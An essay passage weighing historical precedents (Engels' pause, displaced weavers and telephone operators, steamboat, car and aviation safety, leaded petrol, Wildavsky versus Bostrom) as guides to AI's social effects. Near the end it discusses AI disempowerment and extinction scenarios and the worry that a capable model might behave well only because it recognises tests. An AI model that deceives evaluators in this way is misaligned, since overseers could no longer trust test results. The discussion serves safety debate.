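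The comparison with computers has held up moderately well. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) starts from the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David estimated that the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified at the start of the century. He noted that productivity growth had quickened since 1997, as his theory would suggest, though many economists still thought this might be a passing upswing. A self-described "cautious optimist", he expected a recovery but insisted that no market mechanism guarantees one, that a society can waste resources on developments that lead nowhere, and that governments would be foolish simply to wait.

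### Measuring the wait across countries

Factory electrification is only one example, from one rich country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a good deal across technologies and countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

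The lag is hard to measure because most countries have no record of when the first telephone or tractor arrived, and statistics often begin much later. Economists therefore infer it from the shape of the data that do exist. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots the number of landline calls, relative to total output, for six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The six curves seem to have roughly the same shape but are shifted horizontally and vertically. The horizontal shift reflects how late the technology arrived. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) links the vertical shift to how intensively a country uses the technology after it arrives, which may depend on barriers to adoption and on distortions in the economy.

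If telephone calls begin the same climb in 1900 in country A and in 1940 in country B, B's adoption lag is 40 years longer than A's. If B's curve also stays at half the height of A's, B uses telephones half as much for its size. The economists fit a model to many such curves together and use it to convert the sideways shifts between them into years since the invention.

The estimate is fairly stable. A draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, puts it at 41. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the later study uses the same kind of model and builds on the earlier data.

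The 45 years is the average wait before a technology first arrives in a country, and the average includes many poor countries. The time a society needs to absorb the technology comes on top of that. Measured by arrival, the United States got electric power almost at once, in the early 1880s, and everything Devine describes came afterwards.

Even with shorter lags, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person, and that mostly the same countries lead in each technology. The gaps close by about 4 percent a year, which halves them in roughly 17 years. They have closed three times as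 fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Software available through a browser may arrive with almost no delay, but people still have to reorganise their work around it.

### Engels' pause

American manufacturers who put off rebuilding mostly lost profits they might have made sooner. Workers in Britain's Industrial Revolution lost much more. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the workers' condition in an 1845 book. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 percent, while the real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

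Allen's yearly rates show where the pause was worst.

| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of the real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The average real wage stayed flat between 1800 and 1830, even as the famous inventions of the period came into use. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have seen no rise in the average wage by age 45. Meanwhile, owners of capital gained, as the share of national income going to profits rose from 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half.

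Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. In his model, people save out of profits and rents, not wages. New technology makes capital more productive, so demand for it rises. Because there is not yet enough capital, the rate of profit rises from near 10 percent to over 20. The owners invest part of those profits in more machines and buildings. By about the middle of the nineteenth century, the supply of capital has caught up with what the technology requires, and from then on wages rise with output. Allen rejects the view that the pause was bad luck, with poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and then the Corn Laws keeping food expensive. He also doubts that a surplus of farm workers held wages down, because only 36 percent of the British workforce was in agriculture in 1801.

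Allen's simulation of the model from 1760 to 1913 reproduces both the pause and the recovery. His explanation could therefore be right, but the simulation doesn't rule out others, since there is only one British industrial revolution to fit the model to.

Some economic historians doubt there was much of a pause. Gregory Clark believes wages grew faster than the figures Allen relies on show, and output more slowly, so that workers did better than owners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but argues that labour's share of national income changed little. These two claims are compatible because they use different prices. If cloth gets cheaper while bread and rent stay expensive, a mill owner can pay a steady share of his revenue in wages while his workers can buy little more than before. Crafts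 concludes that this period is not an example of labour-saving machines badly hurting labour's share.

Crafts's argument matters to anyone who wants to blame the machines or their owners for the pause, but it made little difference to the workers, who lived on what their wages bought.

### The handloom weavers

The average also obscures what happened to people whose trade disappeared. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which for a time raised the earnings of people who wove it by hand at home. Many others took up the trade, which was quick to learn. Power looms then mechanized weaving too. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. The statistician G. H. Wood estimated that the cotton industry had some 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 43,000 in 1850.

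In Bolton, a weaver who had earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1800 earned less than 10 by the 1820s. Prices also fell after 1815, so what he could buy fell by less, though still severely. The power loom was only one cause. Earnings had begun to fall while power looms were still rare, because too many people had crowded into an easy trade.

Weavers had few good alternatives to the trade. Factory owners wanted women and children, whom they could pay less, and an older weaver who had worked at home for decades had little to offer them. Parliament repeatedly refused the weavers' requests for a minimum wage. A royal commission that reported in 1841 could suggest little except that weavers leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Many of the children did take up other work, so the trade shrank largely as old weavers died and few young people replaced them.

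### Why did wages start to rise?

In Allen's account, the pause ends more or less by itself. Profits finance investment until capital is no longer scarce, and then wages rise. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute this in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the new technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking old ones away, and if workers are strong enough to claim a share of the gains. The railways, for example, created new work for drivers, guards, clerks and engineers.

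In Acemoglu and Johnson's reading, British workers in 1810 could do little because the law forbade them to form unions and hardly any of them could vote. Over the following decades, Parliament legalised unions, limited factory hours and gave more and more working men the vote. In a later paper on the economist David Ricardo and the historian E. P. Thompson, Acemoglu and Johnson use cotton weaving as their main example of an industry that boomed while its workers' real wages stagnated.

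The dates partly support each side. In Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, but most urban working men could not vote until 1867 and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871. This timing weakens an explanation based mainly on political power, though the spread of railways in the 1830s and 1840s fits the part about new tasks. After 1860, real wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen's model can produce a recovery, but workers' votes and unions are at least a plausible reason for its strength.

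If Allen is right, a government that wants to shorten such a pause should encourage investment, and the worst it can do is wait too long. But if Acemoglu and Johnson are right, waiting may achieve nothing, because owners can keep the gains unless someone makes them share.

### The telephone operators

Nineteenth-century records contain little about what became of individual weavers. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross had far better data on a later case, the automation of telephone switching, for their 2024 paper *Answering the Call of Automation*. In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, which let callers dial for themselves.

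Cities changed over in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare a city before and after the change with cities that still had operators. This helped them separate the effects of the machines from those of the Depression, which struck in the middle of the period. They also followed individual women from one census to the next. This is usually difficult because most women changed their surname when they married, but family trees compiled by genealogists connected the records.

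The women who already worked as operators lost out. Ten years later they were less likely to be working at all than operators in cities that had not changed over, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Operators leaving to marry would not account for the difference, since women in the other cities married too.

Younger women fared differently. Most operator jobs in these cities vanished, but the share of young women with a job did not fall, even in the 1930s. They became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants and other services, and some did work that had barely existed before. But operators were only a small part of the female workforce, and offices were hiring in large numbers. Young women would have had a harder time finding work if many occupations had lost jobs at once.

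### Work that did not exist in 1940

In their 2024 paper *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller studied how much of today's work is new. The United States Census Bureau has for decades compiled lists of job titles from people's own descriptions of their work, and the four researchers compared successive editions to find when each title first appeared. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had entered the lists after 1940.

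This is the best single number in the optimists' favour, because hardly anyone in 1940 could have named those jobs. But many new titles are specialised versions of old occupations, so the figure reflects finer specialisation as well as new kinds of work. It also covers the workforce as a whole and doesn't show what happened to people whose old jobs disappeared.

Less encouragingly, Autor and colleagues find in the same paper that much of the new work between 1940 and 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since 1980 it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. They also estimate that automation has reduced demand for labour more over the past four decades than it did before, while the effect of inventions that increase demand for labour has not grown to match.

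### Who does the adjusting

This history gives the optimists a strong case. Mechanisation did not leave Britain with a permanent mass of unemployed weavers, and by 1900 the average real wage was more than double what it had been in 1840. When telephone switchboards were automated, young women found other work. Most Americans now earn their living in occupations that were not listed in 1940. The changes were also slow enough for people to respond while they were happening. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to adopt the electric motor. Earlier societies mostly had the time to adjust that Altman called for in April 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, partly for the same reasons that electricity did.

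The case is much less informative about the workers who were displaced. Suppose a machine replaces a hundred workers, all aged 45, and each earns a third less until retiring at 65. Everyone who starts work after the machine arrives finds a better job than those hundred ever had. Twenty years later, the statistics show a full recovery, even though none of the hundred ever regained their earlier earnings. Something like this happened to telephone operators and the younger women who started work after them, and probably to the weavers too.

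Such losses have also occurred more recently. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms in the early 1980s. About six years later, the workers still earned around 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Recession and the decline of heavy industry contributed more to their layoffs than any single machine did, but their experience shows that a rich modern economy does not automatically reverse such losses.

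Altman's confidence that people will find new things to do can therefore be right for society as a whole but wrong for many of its members. One can still think the losses were worth it, since later generations gained enormously. But the people who bore the losses were mostly not the people who gained, and nobody asked the weavers whether they agreed. A society can also help the people who lose out. Pensions, wage insurance or help with moving would have cost Britain a small part of what it eventually earned from the power loom.

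This history is a limited guide to AI because, in every case, people moved into work that the new machines could not do. A switchboard could not type a letter, and a power loom could not drive a train. We therefore can't use earlier technologies to test Mowshowitz's objection that AI could do the new jobs too.

The other factor is speed, which determines how many people have to change jobs in mid-career. If working lives last forty years and workers are spread evenly by age, a quarter of them retire in any ten years. An occupation that disappears over forty years can shrink through retirement alone if young people stop joining it. If it disappears over ten, three quarters of its workers must find other work, like the operators who lost their jobs and unlike the young women who never became operators.

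## When can a society learn from its accidents?

The argument's third premise is that people survive their mistakes with a technology and can correct them. American steamboats, cars and airliners all support it. All three killed people regularly and then became many times safer, and the records show roughly how.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats opened up the Mississippi and its tributaries in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. But traffic grew enormously, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of how safe the boats were. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions with the distance that passengers and crew travelled on these rivers. Its yearly rates average about 44 explosions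 per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.3 in 1853–60.

Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. The crew kept the fires burning to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Engineers on the rivers knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous but had odd ideas about why, and some had apprenticed for only three months.

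Congress first took an interest in 1824, after a boiler killed 13 people in New York harbour. Members discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they had almost no information about boilers and little time left in the session, and the resolution did not pass, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its researchers experimented from 1831 to 1836 and blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded, and they showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers read it. A government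 report of 1849 that included long extracts from it had a print run of 10,000.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress then passed its first safety law. The law required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no standard to apply, and their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each visit. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect.

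The Act of 1852 was much tougher. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order changes and license engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Over the next eight years, boilers exploded a little more than a third as often as expected from the earlier trend.

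The explosion rate had already fallen by about four fifths before 1852, helped by better iron, better gauges and a separate pump that fed water while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their statistics can't show this, because they measure the effect of the 1852 Act separately but combine research, craftsmanship and everything else in a single trend over time.

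It still took 36 years from the first explosions to an effective law. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles as opposition from owners, disagreement about the causes, and doubts about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere. Even a government with that power could order the wrong thing. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how river engineers revolted against one of the safety devices that the Treasury introduced under the Act.

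### Cars

The American traffic death rate fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1923–27 to 5.5 in 1967 and 2.6 in 1987, according to National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reprint. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which counts deaths slightly differently, estimated a rate of 1.2 for 2024.

Police investigated crashes from the start, but for decades they mostly wanted to know which driver was to blame. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aeroplane crash in 1917, asked instead what people's bodies hit during a crash. His research at Cornell University in the 1940s and 1950s showed that a safer interior could save people even if drivers went on making mistakes. Carmakers were slow to act on it. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked them in 1965, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new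 cars. Seat belts became compulsory equipment in 1968, but most people didn't wear them until states began to require drivers to do so, starting with New York in 1984. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear them.

As with boilers, much of the improvement came before the federal rules. The road death rate per mile driven fell by about 70 percent between the mid-1920s and 1967, as towns put up traffic lights, states licensed drivers and engineers built better roads. It has fallen by nearly 80 percent since then.

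The death rate per mile also makes the safety record look better than it is. Americans drive so much more than they used to that about 39,000 of them died on the roads in 2024, far more than in any year of the mid-1920s. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than three quarters between 2009 and 2022. Federal standards had mainly protected people inside vehicles, and regulators did not propose a standard to protect a pedestrian's head from the front of a car until 2024. Nobody doubted that cars killed pedestrians, but the people with the power to change car design had mostly been working on other problems.

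### Airliners

In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published the best long-run figures for air safety. They count passenger boardings on commercial flights worldwide for each passenger who dies. The table combines figures from Fortune (2025) and ScienceAlert's *Study ranks air safety records and there's some good news*.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
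| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, and passengers are now about 39 times safer than in the first period, as MIT News reports. Progress hasn't slowed, even after the easy fixes were made. The risk still varies widely between countries. Euronews' *Flying on a plane is safer now than ever before, study finds* (2024) gives one death per 80 million passengers for the two safer groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil. Flying is far more dangerous in the remaining countries, though the risk has fallen there too.

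Aviation has an unusually good system for learning. Under international rules dating from 1951, the country where an airliner crashes normally investigates, with help from the country that built it. The investigation is meant to prevent the next crash rather than to assign blame. Flight recorders usually survive. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated crashes since 1967. It can only recommend changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order them and ground a whole fleet within hours.

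Even so, people sometimes die from a cause that investigators have already found. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Regulators grounded them only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346.

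Airlines also learn from accidents that almost happen. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's. The government therefore set up a confidential system in 1976 that lets any pilot or controller report a mistake to NASA, largely without fear of punishment.

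Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched existing records and found more than 15,000 occasions in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners there had come uncomfortably close.

### What made learning possible

Boilers, cars and airliners failed often enough for investigators to see patterns. Failures such as steamboat explosions were hard to miss, and even the worst left nearly everyone alive to learn from them. Investigators could trace the failures to a cause, such as a dry boiler or a steering column, and eventually someone had the power to act on the findings.

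The last condition took longest to meet for boilers and cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* sums up the requirements as enough knowledge to identify a good response and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out, and observes that the two conflict. David Collingridge had described this conflict in a 1980 book. Governments can easily change the course of a new technology but don't yet know what to change, and by the time they know, change is harder because owners and workers depend on the technology as it is.

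Disasters can end the deadlock because they attract far more attention than statistics do. *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act passed, although the data of Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 such deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger number must include other waters, and probably fires and collisions as well. Congress was responding to the horror of these events, even though travel had been getting safer for decades.

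### Leaded petrol and tobacco

Leaded petrol shows how much learning from a mistake depends on how soon the harm appears. In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol stations began to sell fuel containing it in 1923. In October 1924 workers making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey became delirious, and five died. This accident met all the conditions for learning. The newspapers reported it at once, doctors identified the cause, and the manufacturer suspended sales until a government committee could investigate. Factories then made the compound more safely.

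The committee had only months to look for harm to everyone else, and in 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further study, since harm might take years to appear, but the industry paid for and ran most of the research that followed. Lead from car exhaust damaged children's brains so slightly and slowly that parents could not see it happening, and doctors could not trace the damage to a particular car. The geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that people carried far more lead than was natural, and in 1979 Herbert Needleman linked the lead in children's teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

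Society responded within weeks when a substance killed a few workers, but took about half a century to respond when the same substance harmed millions of children.

Cigarettes killed far more people than boilers did, but the harm was harder to trace because smokers typically develop lung cancer decades after starting, and many never do. Americans took up cigarettes in large numbers after 1900. Careful studies in Britain and the United States tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, confirmed the link in 1964. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence during those years and long afterward. An executive at one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Smoking among American adults has fallen from about 42 percent in 1965 to around 11 percent today, which is learning of a kind, but it came too late for millions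 of people.

When a harm develops slowly, those who cause it have time to grow rich and to influence the research. Better statistics help because they can reveal a pattern that no individual could notice, but someone has to collect them before knowing what they will show.

### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear weapons fail the test for a different reason. A full-scale nuclear war would be highly visible and easy to trace, but there might be no institution left to investigate it. Armed forces therefore have to learn from false alarms and narrow escapes.

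Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined how well the American military had learned from its accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm against saboteurs. The alarm also rang at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

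Sagan found that commanders often hid such episodes, blamed a junior operator, or treated them as proof that the safeguards worked, though he had expected to find an organisation that learned well. Fixing one fault also didn't prevent the next. In November 1979 a training program ran on the live warning system and displayed a massive Soviet attack. The Air Force then moved such tests to a separate building, but seven months later a faulty computer chip set off another false warning.

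Optimists answer that no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and no false alarm has started a war, partly because people took the near misses seriously. But this record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of an accidental war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, there would have been a 44 percent chance of getting through all 81 years without one. People can also conclude from near misses that a fault is harmless, as NASA did before the *Challenger* disaster.

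### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought modern societies had become far too afraid of error. He made the argument in a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacks the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. He thought this rule would prevent people from doing anything new, and that the steam engine would never have survived it. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults, so more faults remain when there are fewer trials.

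Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). A society can rely on anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, or on resilience, which means coping with whatever happens and learning from it. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* describes his view as one in which many people make small ventures into the unknown, some of which end badly, and everyone else learns where the dangers are.

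His best argument is that a government can't know which of the endless possible evils will occur, so if it tries to prevent them all, it will spend heavily on the wrong ones. It will then have less wealth and less varied experience to draw on when something surprising happens. Prevention also has victims who are hard to identify, such as patients who die because a useful drug arrived late.

Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. An earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), went further and said that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

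Short, a sociologist reviewing the book, agreed that people often have to take risks to become safer, but he thought Wildavsky had pushed the point much too far. Many hazards that seem new are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often because governments paid for monitoring. Wildavsky also added up benefits and harms across society, and Short doubted that this would comfort people who suffer from other people's errors. A deckhand scalded in a boiler explosion, for example, didn't choose the boiler. Short also warned that damage to the natural world might be nearing the point where it could not recover.

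Some of Wildavsky's admirers have applied his argument to AI. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) says that precaution interrupts how firms learn from mistakes and improve their products. An earlier post on the same site, *How much precaution is wise* (2019), favors flexible governance even for many dangers that people call existential, but says some controls will have to come in advance.

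### Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most direct reply to Wildavsky in *Existential Risks* (2002), though without mentioning him. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He writes of such risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," and argues that people must therefore foresee the danger and accept the cost of preventing it.

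Bostrom has a good explanation for people's confidence that humanity will recover from disasters. Human instincts and institutions developed through dealing with wild animals, epidemics, car crashes and wars. These killed a great many people, but humanity as a whole recovered every time. That experience is a poor guide to unrecoverable disasters, which can't appear in the historical record because nobody would be left to keep it.

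A critic writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, complained that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and ignores the opportunities it creates. That describes the paper fairly, but it is a weak objection because there are no opportunities after extinction. Wildavsky's point about ignorance is more troubling. In 2002 Bostrom thought the most likely cause of sudden extinction was the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanobots. A government that took his ranking literally would have spent the next twenty years preparing for machines that nobody has come close to building. An ingenious person can also imagine how almost any new technology might lead to extinction, so a rule that forbids every conceivable route to extinction would forbid nearly every new technology.

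Wildavsky and Bostrom both accept that people must prevent disasters they couldn't recover from. They disagree about what to do when such a disaster is possible but nobody can predict it well. Wildavsky's theory recommends resilience when knowledge is poor, but as Bostrom points out, resilience can't help people the disaster has killed. Bostrom recommends foresight, which Wildavsky points out is often wrong.

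American regulation suggests that a society can limit the harm from its mistakes and still learn from them. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) ask why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other hazardous civilian technologies had produced close calls in the United States but no catastrophe, and whether this was just luck. In one of their cases, gene splicing, the protection was deliberate. In 1974 biologists paused the experiments that worried them most, and in 1976 the government issued strict rules for containing them. It relaxed the rules over the following years as tests showed that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. Biologists could still make mistakes and learn from them, but the mistakes stayed inside the laboratory. This worked partly because the field was small and most of its members depended on the government for money.

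### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement between Wildavsky and Bostrom. Suppose a new technology has a 20 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and people learn enough from each accident to halve that risk. After five accidents, the yearly risk is about 0.6 percent. The risks of boilers and airliners fell in a similar way, which makes a strong case for trial and error.

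Now suppose that each accident also has a 10 percent chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 percent. The curve looks the same to the survivors, but four societies in ten never complete it. The result depends heavily on the share of accidents that are unrecoverable:

| Chance that an accident is unrecoverable | Chance of surviving all five |
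|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |

A historian in a surviving society would find five accidents and a falling risk whichever row of the table applied, so she couldn't tell from the falling risk alone how lucky her society was. She would have to study how close each accident came to being much worse.

The example favors Wildavsky more if people also learn to limit the damage, so that each accident halves the chance that the next one is unrecoverable. Their chance of surviving all five then rises to 82 percent. Most of the remaining danger comes from the first accident, which happens before they have learned anything, so precautions taken in advance are most valuable against that one.

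The numbers are invented, and real accidents are not independent draws with fixed odds. The example also assumes people learn only from accidents. If they can learn as much from tests and near misses, they can make the same progress without taking the 10 percent chance each time.

### Which AI harms can society learn from?

Many AI harms meet the conditions about as well as car crashes do. In October 2023, a car knocked a woman in San Francisco into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cameras and sensors recorded the accident. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Spam and crude scams also meet the conditions, as OpenAI found when it monitored how customers used GPT-3.

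Other harms seem harder to trace to their cause, as those of leaded petrol were. If children who rely on chatbots slowly lose the ability to write without them, people will also be able to blame schools, phones and the pandemic. An applicant rejected by a biased program gets a polite refusal with no sign of the bias. Society can learn about such harms only if someone gathers good data early and AI companies don't control the research.

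Failures that happen everywhere at once are even harder to learn from. Wildavsky's theory depends on separate trials, so that others can learn from one person's misfortune. Short pointed out that backups protect a system only if they don't all fail together. If thousands of banks and hospitals run on the same AI model, they may share a flaw, which could harm all of them before any had been warned.

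People disagree most about whether an AI failure could be unrecoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the possibility seriously but sets a high standard of proof. It distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain control over their future. Because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, someone who predicts extinction has to explain both how a disaster would begin and why nobody managed to stop it, survive it or rebuild. Each step needs its own evidence. Disempowerment could come without any disaster, if people handed over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. The paper gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

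Narayanan and Kapoor regard such scenarios as too speculative to guide policy and recommend resilience, much as Wildavsky would have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks disaster is close to certain if developers continue as they are. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, he argued that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable of killing everyone. He thinks weaker systems give poor practice because a system that could not defeat humanity may behave well for that reason alone.

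Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. Christiano agreed that nobody gets a second chance after the critical failure, but he argued that developers can learn beforehand by experimenting on weaker systems, deliberately provoking failures and testing remedies. The agent incidents of 2026 allowed this kind of learning, since developers could stop the agents and study what they had done.

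Christiano's hope depends on small failures resembling large ones. Bostrom notes that smaller meteor impacts help people estimate the probability of one that would destroy the species, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Weak AI systems may be a poor guide to strong ones. A more capable system might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, which would make the results least reliable for the systems that matter most. Christiano replies that developers can study this too, by training weaker models to deceive and checking whether their tests detect the deception.

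## Does getting used to a technology mean that it is under control?

A society that learns from its accidents gradually has less to fear, so people easily take public calm as proof that the society has learned. Many reason this way about AI, pointing out that new technologies have often caused alarm that later died down.

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* makes the argument with nine examples: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would weaken memory. In the 1890s people warned that cycling caused a disfiguring "bicycle face". All nine now seem ordinary, and the article predicts that AI will too. It acknowledges that AI could be different but argues that history makes this a bad bet, because people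 "worry loudly, adapt quietly" and end up better off. Altman makes much the same prediction about wonder instead of fear when he says that "wonders become routine".

The argument has some force. Critics have said nearly the same things about each new medium, and anyone who repeats them about AI should explain what is different this time.

### How panics begin and end

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, examines why these scares keep returning. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics. Today many parents would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones. Two centuries before Preston's study, according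 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context*, some people feared that novels such as *Gulliver's Travels* would tempt the young to copy the risky behaviour in them.

Orben, a psychologist, describes a four-stage cycle. People connect a fast-spreading technology with something that already worries them, such as youth crime. Politicians take up the cause, which lets them defend children and look tough on an industry, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because little of their theory carries over from one technology to the next. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and everyone turns to it.

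Research comes late partly because scientists repeat the same early steps with each new technology. For example, they begin by asking whether radio harms children, and only later find that the answer depends on the child and the programme. When the next technology appears, they ask the broad question again. Meanwhile the old technology becomes harder to change, as Collingridge warned.

Politicians sometimes act without good evidence. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring about laws restricting comics, but adolescent aggression remained a major problem.

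Orben's history supports Dossier's claim that panics pass, but it undermines the conclusion. Evidence did not settle the fear in any of her cases. People mostly stopped worrying about an older technology because a newer one had taken its place, and they would have done so whether or not the older one did harm. Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly. One of her suggestions is a "science court", in which experts would recommend a policy before the evidence was complete and others would monitor the results and correct the policy.

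### Warnings that proved right

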